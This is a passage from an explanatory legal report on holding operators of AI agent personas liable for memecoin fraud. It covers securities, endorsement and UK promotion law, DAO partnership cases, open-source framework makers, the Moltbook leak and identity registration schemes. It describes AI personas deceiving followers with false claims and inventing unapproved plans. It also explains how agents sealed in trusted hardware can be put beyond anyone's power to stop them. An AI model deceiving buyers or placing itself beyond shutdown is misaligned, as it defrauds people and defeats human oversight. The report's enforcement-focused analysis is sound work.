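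Kardashian's post was public, so the SEC could identify her as a promoter without investigating how the token worked. But it did have to treat EMAX as a security, because section 17(b) applies only to securities.

The rule also depends on who paid the promoter. In the "grow the wallet" case, the operator held a coin that others had created. If the operator paid a celebrity $20,000 to praise it, section 17(b) might not apply even if the coin were a security, because the operator was probably not its issuer, underwriter or dealer. A promoter who bought the coin on an exchange and hopes the price will rise hasn't been paid by an issuer, underwriter or dealer either.

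### Why most memecoins fall outside securities law

In February 2025, staff in one of the SEC's divisions said in the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* that typical memecoins aren't securities. They applied the *Howey* test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, under which an arrangement is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from other people's efforts. The staff reasoned that memecoin buyers don't pool their money to build anything, and that the price depends on speculation and market mood. If promoters do little more than hype a coin online and get it listed on trading platforms, that probably isn't the kind of effort *Howey* requires.

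This makes it much harder to use securities law against promoters, since hype is usually all they contribute. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, noted in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that the staff's statement also put most memecoins beyond the SEC's fraud enforcement, and that it was still unclear who would oversee them.

The staff statement had no legal force, but the SEC itself adopted much the same position in March 2026. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) classes memecoins as "digital collectibles", alongside digital art and trading cards. The CFTC (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) regulates derivatives and has some powers over commodities. The interpretation replaces the staff's view, but courts still have the final say on what *Howey* means.

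A coin that isn't a security can still be sold as part of an investment contract if the issuer persuades people to buy by promising to do significant work that should earn the buyers a profit. The promise must come before or during the sale. A detailed plan with a budget and a timetable counts for much more than a vague one. Promises from unconnected fans don't count unless the issuer authorised them or colluded with the fans.

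For persona accounts, much therefore depends on who issued the coin. If the operator issued it and the persona announced that a named team would build a trading app by June and share the income with holders, the coin would look much more like a security. Section 17(b) could then apply to anyone the operator had paid to publicise it. If a stranger created the coin, as with GOAT, the persona's promises generally wouldn't have that effect. An agent might also invent a plan its operator never approved. The operator would call it unauthorised, but buyers would have read it on the project's official account, and the SEC and CFTC think that is one of the places where buyers can reasonably look for promises.

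The law firm Davis Polk considers it uncertain when a token becomes subject to an investment contract and how long it remains subject to one. An enforcer relying on section 17(b) would have to establish whether the token was subject to one on the date of each promotional post.

Congress hasn't settled the matter either. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) would divide responsibility for crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026), the House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025, but in September 2026 it got only 49 of the 60 votes it needed to reach the Senate floor. As Lemmers points out in *SEC's 'Innovation Exemption' Isn't A Substitute For Legislation* (2026), this leaves no new legal boundary between the two agencies.

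Two House Democrats said in December that they hoped to revive the bill in 2027 with stronger investor protections. Senator-elect Andy Barr, a Republican, wants the agencies to model their own rules on the stalled bill in the meantime, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026). Whether the bill passes matters less for outright fraud, because Senate Republicans promised in fact sheets that it would preserve existing anti-fraud powers, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Ahead of Banking Committee Markup, Senate Republicans Release CLARITY Act Fact Sheets*.

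### Fraud and endorsement rules that still apply

The SEC's staff said that other federal and state agencies could still pursue memecoin fraud. A law firm writing on LexBlog expected little memecoin enforcement from the SEC but thought other agencies could act against pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a coin and then sell. Neither wire fraud law nor most state consumer protection laws require the coin to be a security.

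The CFTC may also be able to act, because memecoins could be commodities under the March 2026 interpretation. The agency can pursue intentional or reckless deception in commodity sales. In 2021 it sued John McAfee, the antivirus software pioneer, and an associate, alleging that they had secretly bought tokens, including the memecoin Dogecoin, and sold them after McAfee praised them on Twitter. McAfee died in a Spanish prison that year, and his associate later settled. The alleged deception was the hidden plan to sell, so the case didn't depend on whether a token's creator had paid McAfee.

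The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, cover a much wider range of promotions. They call for endorsers to disclose any connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much it trusts the endorsement. Money, free tokens, a job and a family relationship can all qualify. The disclosure must be hard to miss, but it doesn't normally have to say how much the endorser was paid, so Kardashian's "#AD" label might have satisfied the FTC even though it wasn't enough for the SEC.

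The guides also cover endorsers that only appear to be individuals. If a token project pays an operator to have the persona praise its coin, both the project and the operator may be responsible for disclosing the payment. A fan who bought something with their own money and likes it isn't an endorser under the guides.

The guides are less clear about a promoter who bought the coin independently and wants its price to rise, because that promoter may have no connection to the seller. In a clearer case of undisclosed interest, from 2017, Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell made videos promoting a gambling website without revealing that they owned it. The FTC's complaint against them was its first against individual social media influencers. They settled by agreeing to disclose such connections, without having to pay anything.

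The FTC's guides aren't binding rules, so the agency still has to prove that the promotion was deceptive under section 5. It also faces the same obstacles to recovering money as it does in a case against an operator. Buyers who want their money back would have to sue under state law and show that the hidden payment influenced their decision.

### The UK's restriction on financial promotions

In the UK, promoting a memecoin can be illegal even if the coin isn't a security. Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars anyone acting in the course of business from inviting or inducing people to invest, unless they are an authorised firm, an authorised firm has approved the promotion, or an exemption applies. Parliament extended this restriction to most transferable cryptoassets from October 2023, and crypto businesses registered with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can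 also issue their own promotions. Breaking the restriction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

A prosecutor would have to prove that the promoter made or caused the promotion, that it was an invitation or inducement to invest, and that the promoter was acting in the course of business. The promotion doesn't have to be false. A paid promoter would probably meet the business test, while someone sharing a joke with friends wouldn't. An authorised firm would have to approve the post even if the promoter disclosed the payment.

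The Act covers people who cause a promotion, so it could also apply to a funder who pays for a marketing campaign or an operator whose software writes the posts. A person who took all reasonable precautions has a defence, but an operator who never read the posts might find it hard to use.

The restriction covers promotions from abroad that can have an effect in the UK. An FCA investigator can easily find an American promoter's posts but may have no practical way to bring that person to court. The FCA has used the restriction against financial influencers promoting other products, and it can ask platforms to remove posts.

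### The free-speech objection

People share an AI persona's posts because they are funny, strange or newsworthy, and sometimes to warn others about them. If sharing a post could make people liable for what the agent said, many would stop, including journalists and researchers. Famous people would have the most to fear, because an enforcer looking for publicity would start with them. Even an innocent promoter might have to pay a lawyer to get a case dismissed. The justices in *Taamneh* had a similar worry about making people liable for messages they merely deliver.

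Disclosure duties depend on payment rather than opinion. A paid promoter can still praise the coin and the persona, as long as followers know about the payment. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court accepted that a state could require advertisers to include plain factual information that helped prevent deception. In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington applied similar reasoning to section 17(b), in a case about a stock-market magazine and the companies it featured. Suspending a promoter's account restricts far more speech than requiring disclosure, because it also removes their views on everything else.

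This reply doesn't justify every rule that enforcers might use. The UK restriction can prohibit an honest, fully disclosed recommendation because no authorised firm approved it. Its supporters can argue that most people can't judge these products and that a warning label does little to protect them. But that is an argument for limiting speech, and an American court would probably examine such a rule much more closely. Aiding-and-abetting claims also go beyond disclosure. They are easier to justify when the promoter knew about a specific lie, but hard to justify when the promoter only made a dishonest character more popular.

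An enforcer can avoid much of the problem by looking for payments before looking at opinions. A transfer from the operator's wallet to a promoter shortly before a favourable post is a good lead. But people can send tokens without any agreement, as strangers did with Truth Terminal, so the enforcer would still need evidence that the promoter had agreed to something in return.

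## Agents with several operators, or with none who can stop them

The operator in the "grow the wallet" case wrote the instruction, held the wallet key and owned the X account, so a single court order could have covered all three. Agents are harder to deal with when several people share the controls, when token holders govern the agent by vote, when strangers each run their own copy of the same software, or when the creator has locked the agent inside sealed hardware.

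When several people control an agent, an enforcer has several suspects who can blame one another. If they control it by voting, there can be thousands of potential defendants, most of them pseudonymous. When strangers run copies of an agent, stopping one copy leaves the rest running. If an agent is sealed so that no one can stop it, its creator may be well known but can't obey an order to switch it off.

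### Control divided among several people

Suppose three people run the agent in the "grow the wallet" case, and followers lose the same $300,000. Ana wrote the prompt but never touched the money, Ben held the wallet key but never saw a post, and Cara only lent the login to her X account.

An enforcer can stop the agent without settling who is to blame. A court can order Cara to disconnect the software from her account and Ben to leave the money where it is. Under US federal rules, an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and acts together with a defendant, so Ana couldn't simply move the character to a friend's account. If the wallet needs signatures from two out of three keys, for example, an order against Ben alone wouldn't recover the money. The blockchain often shows how many signatures a wallet requires, so the enforcer can check before going to court.

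Compensation depends on whether the three are jointly liable. Under joint and several liability, the followers can collect their whole loss from any one defendant, who can then usually seek contributions from the others. Suppose a jury puts 50% of the fault on Ana, 30% on Ben and 20% on Cara, and only Cara can pay. She owes the full $300,000 under joint and several liability, but if each defendant owes only their own share, she owes $60,000 and the followers cannot recover the rest. California keeps joint liability for economic losses like these, but many states have limited or abolished it.

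Joint liability only helps against people who are already liable. If the three agreed to deceive followers, conspiracy law makes each of them liable for what the others did to carry out the plan. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court applied a similar rule to crimes that a partner commits to further a conspiracy. A group chat about the fake exchange listing would therefore be valuable evidence. Without an agreement, the court has to assess each person's part separately.

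### Apportioning the blame

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to do this when an AI system stands between the people and the harm. The system can't be a defendant, so they treat its design as evidence about the people who built and used it. They look at three features:

- The goals built into the system are evidence of what its makers and users intended.
- Its ability to predict outcomes, including any warnings in its logs, is evidence of what they could have foreseen.
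- Its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were.

The court then draws a graph of the people, organisations and AI agents involved, with arrows showing who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label, such as "wrote the prompt", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light for how much that influence matters legally given the three features.

Their worked example is a program called CreatorBot, which launches other bots that copy protected material. They suppose that its developer rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance, ignored warnings in the system's logs and relied on a simple blocklist, so the developer's arrow is heavy. The user's arrow is light if they innocently asked for a report on renewable energy, especially if the software never revealed that it had launched other bots. It is heavy if they told CreatorBot to get past a competitor's access restrictions, and that instruction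 might relieve the developer of some or all of the liability.

The same method could be used on Ana, Ben and Cara:

| Link to the agent | Evidence for a heavy weight | Evidence for a light weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's prompt | She deleted a rule against unverified claims because it was hurting sales | She required a check on every factual claim |
| Ben's wallet key | He saw the false posts and approved sales straight after them | He kept a backup key and never used it |
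| Cara's account | She muted people who pointed out the fake listing | She lent her login for what she thought was a joke account |
| The framework maker's code | The maker advertised it as a way to fool buyers | The code is general-purpose and the maker had no contact with the group |

The weights don't translate into percentages. Two heavy arrows and a light one could mean a split of 45-45-10 or 60-35-5, and with $300,000 at stake that changes Ana's share by $45,000. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a judge or jury would have to settle the weights from the evidence, and that claimants must still prove causation and damages. Their example is also generous, because it assumes that the developer has revealing documents on file, while a pseudonymous group may have kept nothing.

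The log evidence would help more with negligence than with fraud. If the agent had logged that the exchange listing was unconfirmed, a court could treat that as evidence of what a reasonable operator would have foreseen. It wouldn't show that Ben, who never opened the log, knew the post was false.

### Agents governed by vote

In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, token holders vote on decisions, and software on a blockchain may carry out the results. A DAO could run a persona by voting on the persona's prompt or on how to spend its money. Most memecoins give their holders no such power. Owning GOAT, for instance, doesn't give anyone a vote on what Truth Terminal posts. An enforcer should therefore check what token holders can change by voting before treating them as operators.

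Two California cases show who a court might hold responsible, though neither involved an AI agent. In the first, a company called bZeroX ran software for making leveraged bets on crypto prices and held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and direct the funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that the founders believed this would put the software beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the agency settled with bZeroX and its two founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, and sued the DAO.

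The DAO had no office or director to receive the court papers, so the CFTC sent them through a help chat box on the website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Four outside groups, including the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, challenged this. The judge, William Orrick (2022), thought the DAO clearly knew about the case but ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well, because they were token holders it could identify. He relied on a California statute about serving associations that have no agent to accept papers (Baker McKenzie, 2022). He then ruled that service was complete. The CFTC didn't have to serve every token holder (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023).

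Someone suing a persona could ask to serve papers by direct message, but a judge would probably also expect them to serve any operator or voter they can name. They could also ask to serve papers through the donation wallet. In 2022 a New York court let a crypto exchange serve unknown hackers by sending their wallet a token with a link to the court papers.

The CFTC argued that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association. California's statute, as quoted in the National Law Review, defines this as a group of two or more people "joined by mutual consent for common lawful purpose". Proskauer points out that the CFTC counted only token holders who had voted as members. Someone with a large holding could therefore avoid membership by never voting. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this approach would discourage people from taking part in governance.

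Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment against it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, banned further violations and ordered the removal of the website. He wrote that removing it "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect". He also treated the transfer from company to DAO, apparently made to avoid regulation, as a reason to expect more violations.

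The judge in a default case assumes the properly pleaded facts are true, so this ruling is weaker authority than one made after a contested trial. The DAO was the only defendant, and the court didn't order any individual voter to pay.

In the second case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a token buyer did try to reach individual members. Lido DAO runs a service that lets people earn rewards on their crypto. Goldman recounts in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* that it raised its first capital mainly by selling tokens to the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. Andrew Samuels later bought tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO, those three firms and a fourth, Robot Ventures, alleging that the tokens were unregistered securities. Because the investors were established firms, they could be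 reached without a chat box.

The DAO didn't appear in court, although a related company did, according to a case summary from the legal research service Midpage. The defence argued that Lido was only software and that nobody could sue it. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let most of the case proceed, holding that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that the three larger firms stayed in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took a meaningful part in governance. He hadn't alleged that Robot Ventures did, so the judge dismissed the claims against it.

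Judge Chhabria decided only that three of the four firms would be partners if the allegations were true. The Defiant reported that he had found all four to be partners, which is wrong about Robot Ventures and overstates the ruling on the other three.

The partnership theory is a much greater threat to token holders than the Ooki judgment, because each partner can owe the whole loss. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* mentions an earlier case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, over a hack of the DAO that became Ooki. In 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let a negligence claim proceed, accepting that holders of the DAO's governance tokens could be partners. Followers of a persona run by a DAO would have a similar claim. Marc Andreessen's firm was easier to sue than he was, partly because its Lido tokens gave it a vote, while his gift to Truth Terminal gave him none.

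An enforcer would look first for large, named holders who had voted on the agent's conduct. The blockchain often records which addresses voted, when and for what. Someone who voted to have the persona promote a coin is far more involved than someone with ten tokens who voted on its profile picture. Partnership law doesn't clearly distinguish between the two, and in theory either could owe the full $300,000. Courts haven't yet had to decide whether that is fair to the small voter.

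### Strangers running the same framework

An order against one operator doesn't bind a stranger who runs another copy of the same open-source framework, so an enforcer may be tempted to pursue the framework's maker, who often uses a real name. Stopping the maker wouldn't disable the copies. When X suspended the accounts of ElizaOS and its founder in 2025, existing users still had the code. Pursuing the maker could still help victims if the maker has money to compensate them.

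The closest precedents on publishing general-purpose code come from crypto. In *Risley v. Uniswap*, buyers lost money on scam tokens they traded through Uniswap, software that lets anyone create a market in any token. They couldn't identify the tokens' issuers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, its founder Hayden Adams and several investors. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in 2023, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody used the car to rob a bank. A federal appeals court upheld her ruling on the securities claims in February 2025 but returned the state-law claims to her. She dismissed those in March 2026, reasoning that creating an environment in which fraud could happen isn't the same as helping to commit it.

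Failla distinguished the general code behind every Uniswap market from the code that the scammers wrote for their own tokens. An agent framework is like the general code, and an operator's character file is like the token code. The maker of a framework may have an even better defence than Uniswap Labs, because Uniswap Labs also ran a website where people could trade the tokens.

This result can change when nobody can control the software, as the Tornado Cash cases show. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a crypto mixer, on a sanctions list, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. Several users challenged the decision, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a federal appeals court held that the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The sanctions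 statute therefore didn't allow the Treasury to block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and in April a Texas judge barred it from enforcing the original decision.

*Van Loon* doesn't protect the people who write such code. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the mixer's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury couldn't agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Prosecutors went beyond the publication of the code and stressed that Storm and his partners had run and profited from a service that included the website most customers used to access the mixer.

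Storm asked Failla, who was also the judge in his case, to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors asked in March 2026 to retry him that October on the two undecided charges. Failla heard arguments on Storm's request in April, and both requests were still undecided that spring. The Justice Department had softened its general position two weeks after the verdict, when a senior official said that writing code without ill intent wasn't a crime.

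A framework maker is therefore fairly safe from liability if it only publishes general-purpose code. The risk grows if it also runs the agents on its own servers, takes a cut of each token sale or continues to serve a customer after seeing proof of fraud. Advertising a framework as a way to trick token buyers would also be risky, by analogy with *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), which Mukherjee and Chang cite. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a company could be liable for promoting its software as a way to infringe copyright. Offering a ready-made tool for issuing memecoins, such as the Token Launcher in the Eliza family, isn't enough by itself to make the maker liable, because issuing a memecoin is generally lawful.

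### Many accounts with few owners on Moltbook

A few operators can run a large number of agents. In early 2026 Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found an exposed database that linked those agents to only about 17,000 human owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives the ratio as 88 agents per owner. Gal Nagli, who leads the firm's research on exposed systems, wrote in a blog post that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", as Fortune (2026) reported.

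The ratio is only an average. Moltbook didn't limit how fast people could register agents, so one person with a simple script could have created a huge number. If a single owner had registered 500,000, the others would have averaged about 59 each. The 17,000 owners are account records, and one person may have opened several. Most of these agents probably weren't raising money, so the figure is little help in estimating how many people run fundraising personas.

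The way the records were organised may be more useful to an enforcer than the ratio. Moltbook kept owners' email addresses and X handles in the same database as their agents, so with one request to the company an enforcer could have grouped suspicious accounts by owner, including accounts it had not yet noticed. That would be a quick way to test whether a few people were behind the 136 names that posted the same token message.

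The same leak makes some of this evidence unreliable. The database also contained the secret tokens that let each agent post, so anyone who found them could have posted as any agent. Wiz edited an existing post to prove that outsiders could do so. *Lessons from Moltbook*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this ambiguity about attribution. Moltbook had fixed the flaw by 1 February 2026, but an enforcer using an earlier post against an owner needs separate evidence, such as server logs or a payment.

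### Which human, and which AI?

Owner records help establish "thin" identity, the link between an AI agent and a human. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, a way to tell one AI agent from another. For an owner with 88 accounts on Moltbook, thin identity means knowing who the owner is, but thick identity is needed to know whether the accounts are 88 agents or one agent with 88 names.

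This is difficult because software doesn't have a body. An operator can copy an agent, give the copy a new prompt or replace the model behind it while the character's name stays the same. Arbel and colleagues therefore define an agent as a collection of AI systems that act together toward a reasonably consistent set of goals.

The paper proposes telling agents apart so that the law can penalise the agents as well as their owners. An owner may be abroad, unable to pay or unable to foresee what an agent will do. The paper compares the owner to an employer whose worker commits a murder, where the law can punish the worker whether or not the employer was at fault. Software can't go to prison, but a capable agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the threat of losing them might influence what it does. The paper doesn't test this theoretical argument on real agents. Penalising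 the agent also matters less for a typical fundraising persona, whose operator can easily check its posts, so thin identity is nearly always enough.

They propose one remedy for both problems, a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. The managing agent would hold a master key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as approval to spend up to $100. Every official act would carry a digital signature that could be traced to the A-corp and from there to its owners. The A-corp couldn't escape liability by claiming that an agent had exceeded its authority.

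Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce thick identity. An agent that shares its key with one with different goals could lose the A-corp's money, so it would have a reason to choose its partners carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and close.

The proposal would give owners limited liability by default. If an A-corp had run the "grow the wallet" agent and held only the $80,000, the followers could have ended up $220,000 short. Courts could still pursue owners who had underfunded the A-corp, mixed its money with their own or directed the fraud themselves. Arbel and colleagues are open to full liability if experience shows it is needed. They also hope that limited liability will encourage people to use A-corps, but it offers little to an operator who already avoids liability by staying anonymous. The signatures would also prove only that somebody used a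 key, not that its owner did, as the leaked Moltbook tokens show.

### Agents sealed inside hardware

With a trusted execution environment, a creator can give an agent a key that no person has ever seen. The usual process has four steps:

1. The creator loads the agent's program onto a machine with a suitable processor, which calculates a fingerprint of the code. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint.
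2. The program runs in encrypted memory that the machine's owner isn't meant to be able to read.
3. The program generates a random secret key inside that memory and works out the matching wallet address. Only the address leaves.
4. The processor signs a statement, known as an attestation, that ties the address to the fingerprint. Outsiders can check the signature with the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with published code.

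The program can take over a social media account in a similar way, by changing the passwords for the account and its recovery email to ones it generated. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and a team from the crypto research group Flashbots did this with an X persona called tee_hee_he. They included a timer that would return the passwords to them after about a week. During that week they could truthfully have said that they couldn't log in, even though they had designed the agent to give the account back.

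An attestation shows which code is running and which key it holds. It doesn't show that nobody can stop the agent, and creators often keep some power over it. An enforcer should check for the following before accepting that a creator has none:

| Power | What to find out | What its holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Who can approve new code, and does the new version inherit the key? | Install a version that stops posting and repays buyers |
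| Hosting | Who owns or rents the machine? | Switch it off |
| Payment | Who pays for the server and the calls to the model? | Stop paying |
| Model access | Whose customer account does the agent use? | Close the account or revoke its key |
| Account recovery | Who controls the phone number or developer login linked to the persona? | Regain access or disconnect the program |

The power to update is the most valuable of these because it may be the only one that can recover the money. Many sealed agents get their keys from a separate service so that they can survive a restart, and the service releases the keys only to approved code. Whoever controls the list of approved code, which could be the creator, a company or the voters of a DAO, may be able to replace the agent with a program that carries out court orders.

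Hosting is the easiest to use, because the host can cut the power to sealed hardware even though it can't read the secrets inside. But if the only copy of the wallet key is in the machine, cutting the power could make the $80,000 permanently unreachable, so an enforcer should first look for a backup or an update route. Suspending the X account carries no such risk and would stop the persona from posting there in the meantime.

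The hardware may also be less secure than its makers intend. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a prosecutor could get with a search warrant. Recovering a particular agent's key would still take specialist work and might fail.

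Some creators may really have given up all control over their agent. It would run code that nobody can update, pay for its own servers in crypto and move to a new host when an old one drops it. A US court generally won't punish someone for failing to do the impossible, but the creator would have to prove that they couldn't comply, and some courts don't accept that inability as an excuse if the creator deliberately caused it.

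The creator could still be liable for releasing the agent. A negligence claim could focus on the decision to launch it without a way to stop it. The Ooki judge held the apparent attempt to escape regulation against the DAO. In 2024 a Dutch court went further and convicted Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, of money laundering. It didn't excuse him for being unable to intervene, since he and his partners had chosen to build the mixer that way. It sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed. But punishing the creator of a sealed agent wouldn't stop the agent, which could keep posting until the platform suspended its account or it could no longer pay for a server.

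## Requiring a named person before an agent is deployed

Registration requires a person to give their name to somebody before their agent can post, trade or take payments. An enforcer can later ask for that name instead of working it out from login records and wallet transfers. Unmasking orders and searches of a vendor's logs begin after the harm, when the operator may already have wiped the server and moved the money.

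This could be particularly useful for sealed agents, since the creator's name would be on file before they gave up control. It would help less when several people run an agent together. If Ana, Ben and Cara had needed to register their agent, they could have named Cara, who only lent her X login and may have known least about the scheme.

### How registration works

Many proposals rely on a verifiable credential, a digital statement that carries the signature of whoever issued it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe the three parties involved: an issuer that vouches for a fact, a holder that keeps the credential, and a verifier that checks it. With an AI agent, the process could run like this:

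1. A person proves their identity to an issuer, such as a government agency or a company that checks passports.
2. The agent's software generates a secret key, which it keeps, and a matching public key. The issuer signs a credential stating that a person it has checked is behind the agent with that public key.
3. When the agent connects to a platform or an exchange, it presents the credential and signs a message with its secret key. The platform checks both signatures and keeps a record.
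4. If the agent later defrauds someone, an enforcer takes the record to the issuer, which discloses the name if the enforcer meets the conditions for opening the link.

An agent's credential doesn't have to contain the person's name, so a platform can learn that somebody is accountable without learning who. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a claimant needs two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a person. Even a perfect register of owners doesn't help if nobody can show which agent wrote the post.

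### Linking a bot to a human's account

X already has a simple version of registration. It requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in the bio and link to an account that a human manages. Operators also need X's approval before they let an AI write replies. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the label shows everyone which human-run account manages the bot. If Truth Terminal followed these rules, a reader could get from its profile to Andy Ayrey's in one click.

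The weakness is that the human-run account can be as pseudonymous as the persona, because X doesn't require users to display their real identity. An operator who wants to hide could open a second account under an invented name and link the two the same afternoon. Even so, an enforcer can use the human-run account's login records, and the account may also have years of posts to people who know its owner.

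When Moltbook launched, owners claimed an agent by posting a verification code on X, which tied the agent to an X handle but not to a legal name.

X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026, which suggests that many operators ignore its *Automation rules*, although the figure doesn't show how many accounts lacked a label. Those rules list hiding an account's posts from search results and suspending the account as possible penalties. An operator who refuses to name anyone therefore risks losing the account, which is what would have happened without registration.

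### Company and public identifiers

Businesses that use many agents increasingly want to know who is responsible for each one. He et al. describe products from companies such as Okta and Ping Identity that register every agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation and record what it does. The evidence comes from the sellers' own marketing, so it shows what the products offer but not how well they work. The products also suit employers that already know their staff, whereas the operator of a persona account usually answers to nobody.

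"Know Your Agent" schemes are more relevant to followers because they publish an agent's owner and track record, though this would leave the operator with no anonymity. A donor could look up the persona before sending money, which none of the after-the-fact methods allow.

Ramil and colleagues propose a system without a central registrar, because people can copy and retire agents too quickly, and on too many platforms, for one body to keep up. Each agent has an identifier derived from its own keys, a fingerprint of its model, a record of how it normally behaves, and a time-limited authorisation from a human. The fingerprint and the behaviour record are meant to reveal when somebody has secretly replaced the model, for example after building a good reputation with an honest one.

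However, anyone can create such identifiers at almost no cost. Ramil and colleagues recognise that an attacker could run a swarm of agents, each with a valid identity, and offer a proof that their system resists this under stated assumptions. But the humans in their system log in with existing methods or simple identifiers of their own. An enforcer could follow a valid chain of signatures from a post to a human's identifier and still not have a name, because nobody had checked that person's documents.

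### What the AI AGENT Act would register

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the bill as a consumer protection measure for e-commerce. It would let shoppers send their own agent to Amazon, for instance, instead of using Amazon's. Goodman's description is more accurate than CyberScoop's, which presented an earlier draft as a way for people to "establish human ownership" of agents on social media and elsewhere, making it sound like a register of persona accounts.

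The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers "custodial user agents", which act for a user on platforms with more than 50 million US customers. Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the special interfaces that the draft would require these platforms to maintain. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first, and it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The register would list the providers but not the people who use their agents.

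People who run such an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so an operator whose agent manages the operator's own X account might fall within the definition. But the agent would owe its duties to its user, who is also the operator. It would have to follow the operator's directions, protect the operator's data and keep a log that the operator could see and ask it to delete. The draft gives the people who read the posts no comparable protection.

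The draft lets platforms refuse unregistered agents and agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, but it doesn't require them to, and it doesn't ban unregistered agents itself. A platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, which could overrule the platform.

The bill might still help indirectly. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it would have NIST, the US standards agency, identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status. Platforms could reuse those standards for persona accounts. The firm described the bill as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

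### China's split between the name and the agent

China's national agent-identity layer aims to make agents traceable without telling platforms who owns them, using a method that He et al. call split-knowledge binding. They wrote before the system's public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026. They aren't neutral, because most of them work for organisations that built or run the system, and the lead author's company owns part of the joint venture that operates it.

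Two government bodies each hold half of the link. The Ministry of Public Security runs a national service that checks people's identities online, while the State Information Center, which belongs to a different branch of government, keeps the register of agents. An individual registers an agent in four steps:

1. The Center's app sends the person to the ministry's service, which verifies their identity, including with a face check.
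2. The ministry sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number but no name. Other organisations would receive a different number for the same person, so they can't use it to match their records.
3. The person registers the agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential. The credential contains neither the name nor the reference number.
4. The agent proves that it has a valid credential each time it calls a service that asks for one, and the service keeps the record.

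To trace an agent, a legal authority has to compel the Center to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to say whose number it is. No other combination of parties can trace the agent.

| Who shares their records | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The platform alone | Which agent made a call, but not whose it is |
| Several platforms | What the agent did on all of them, because its public identifier stays the same |
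| The Center alone | Which agents belong to the same unnamed person |
| The ministry alone | Who has verified their identity, but not which agents they run |
| The platform and the Center | What the agent did and which other agents its owner has, but no name |
| The platform and the ministry | No name, because neither can match the agent to a reference number |
| The Center and the ministry, under compulsion | The name, which only the legal authority that compelled them can connect to the agent |

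This protects operators well against companies and against a leak or a dishonest employee at either agency, but much less against the government, which can compel both agencies. He and colleagues admit that only law and policy, not any technical barrier, would prevent an improper request. Each agency may log its own step, but no single body can currently combine the logs to check whether a trace was proper.

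They also concede that a cryptographic version would resist abuse better. It would reveal a name only if several bodies cooperated, say three out of five. But the state would probably appoint those bodies too.

A follower who lost money couldn't find out the operator's name and would have to persuade an authority to start a trace. The trace might also fail, because registration is voluntary under current Chinese law and a service that doesn't ask for a credential has no record linking the post to a registered agent.

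The designs therefore give the name to different people at different times:

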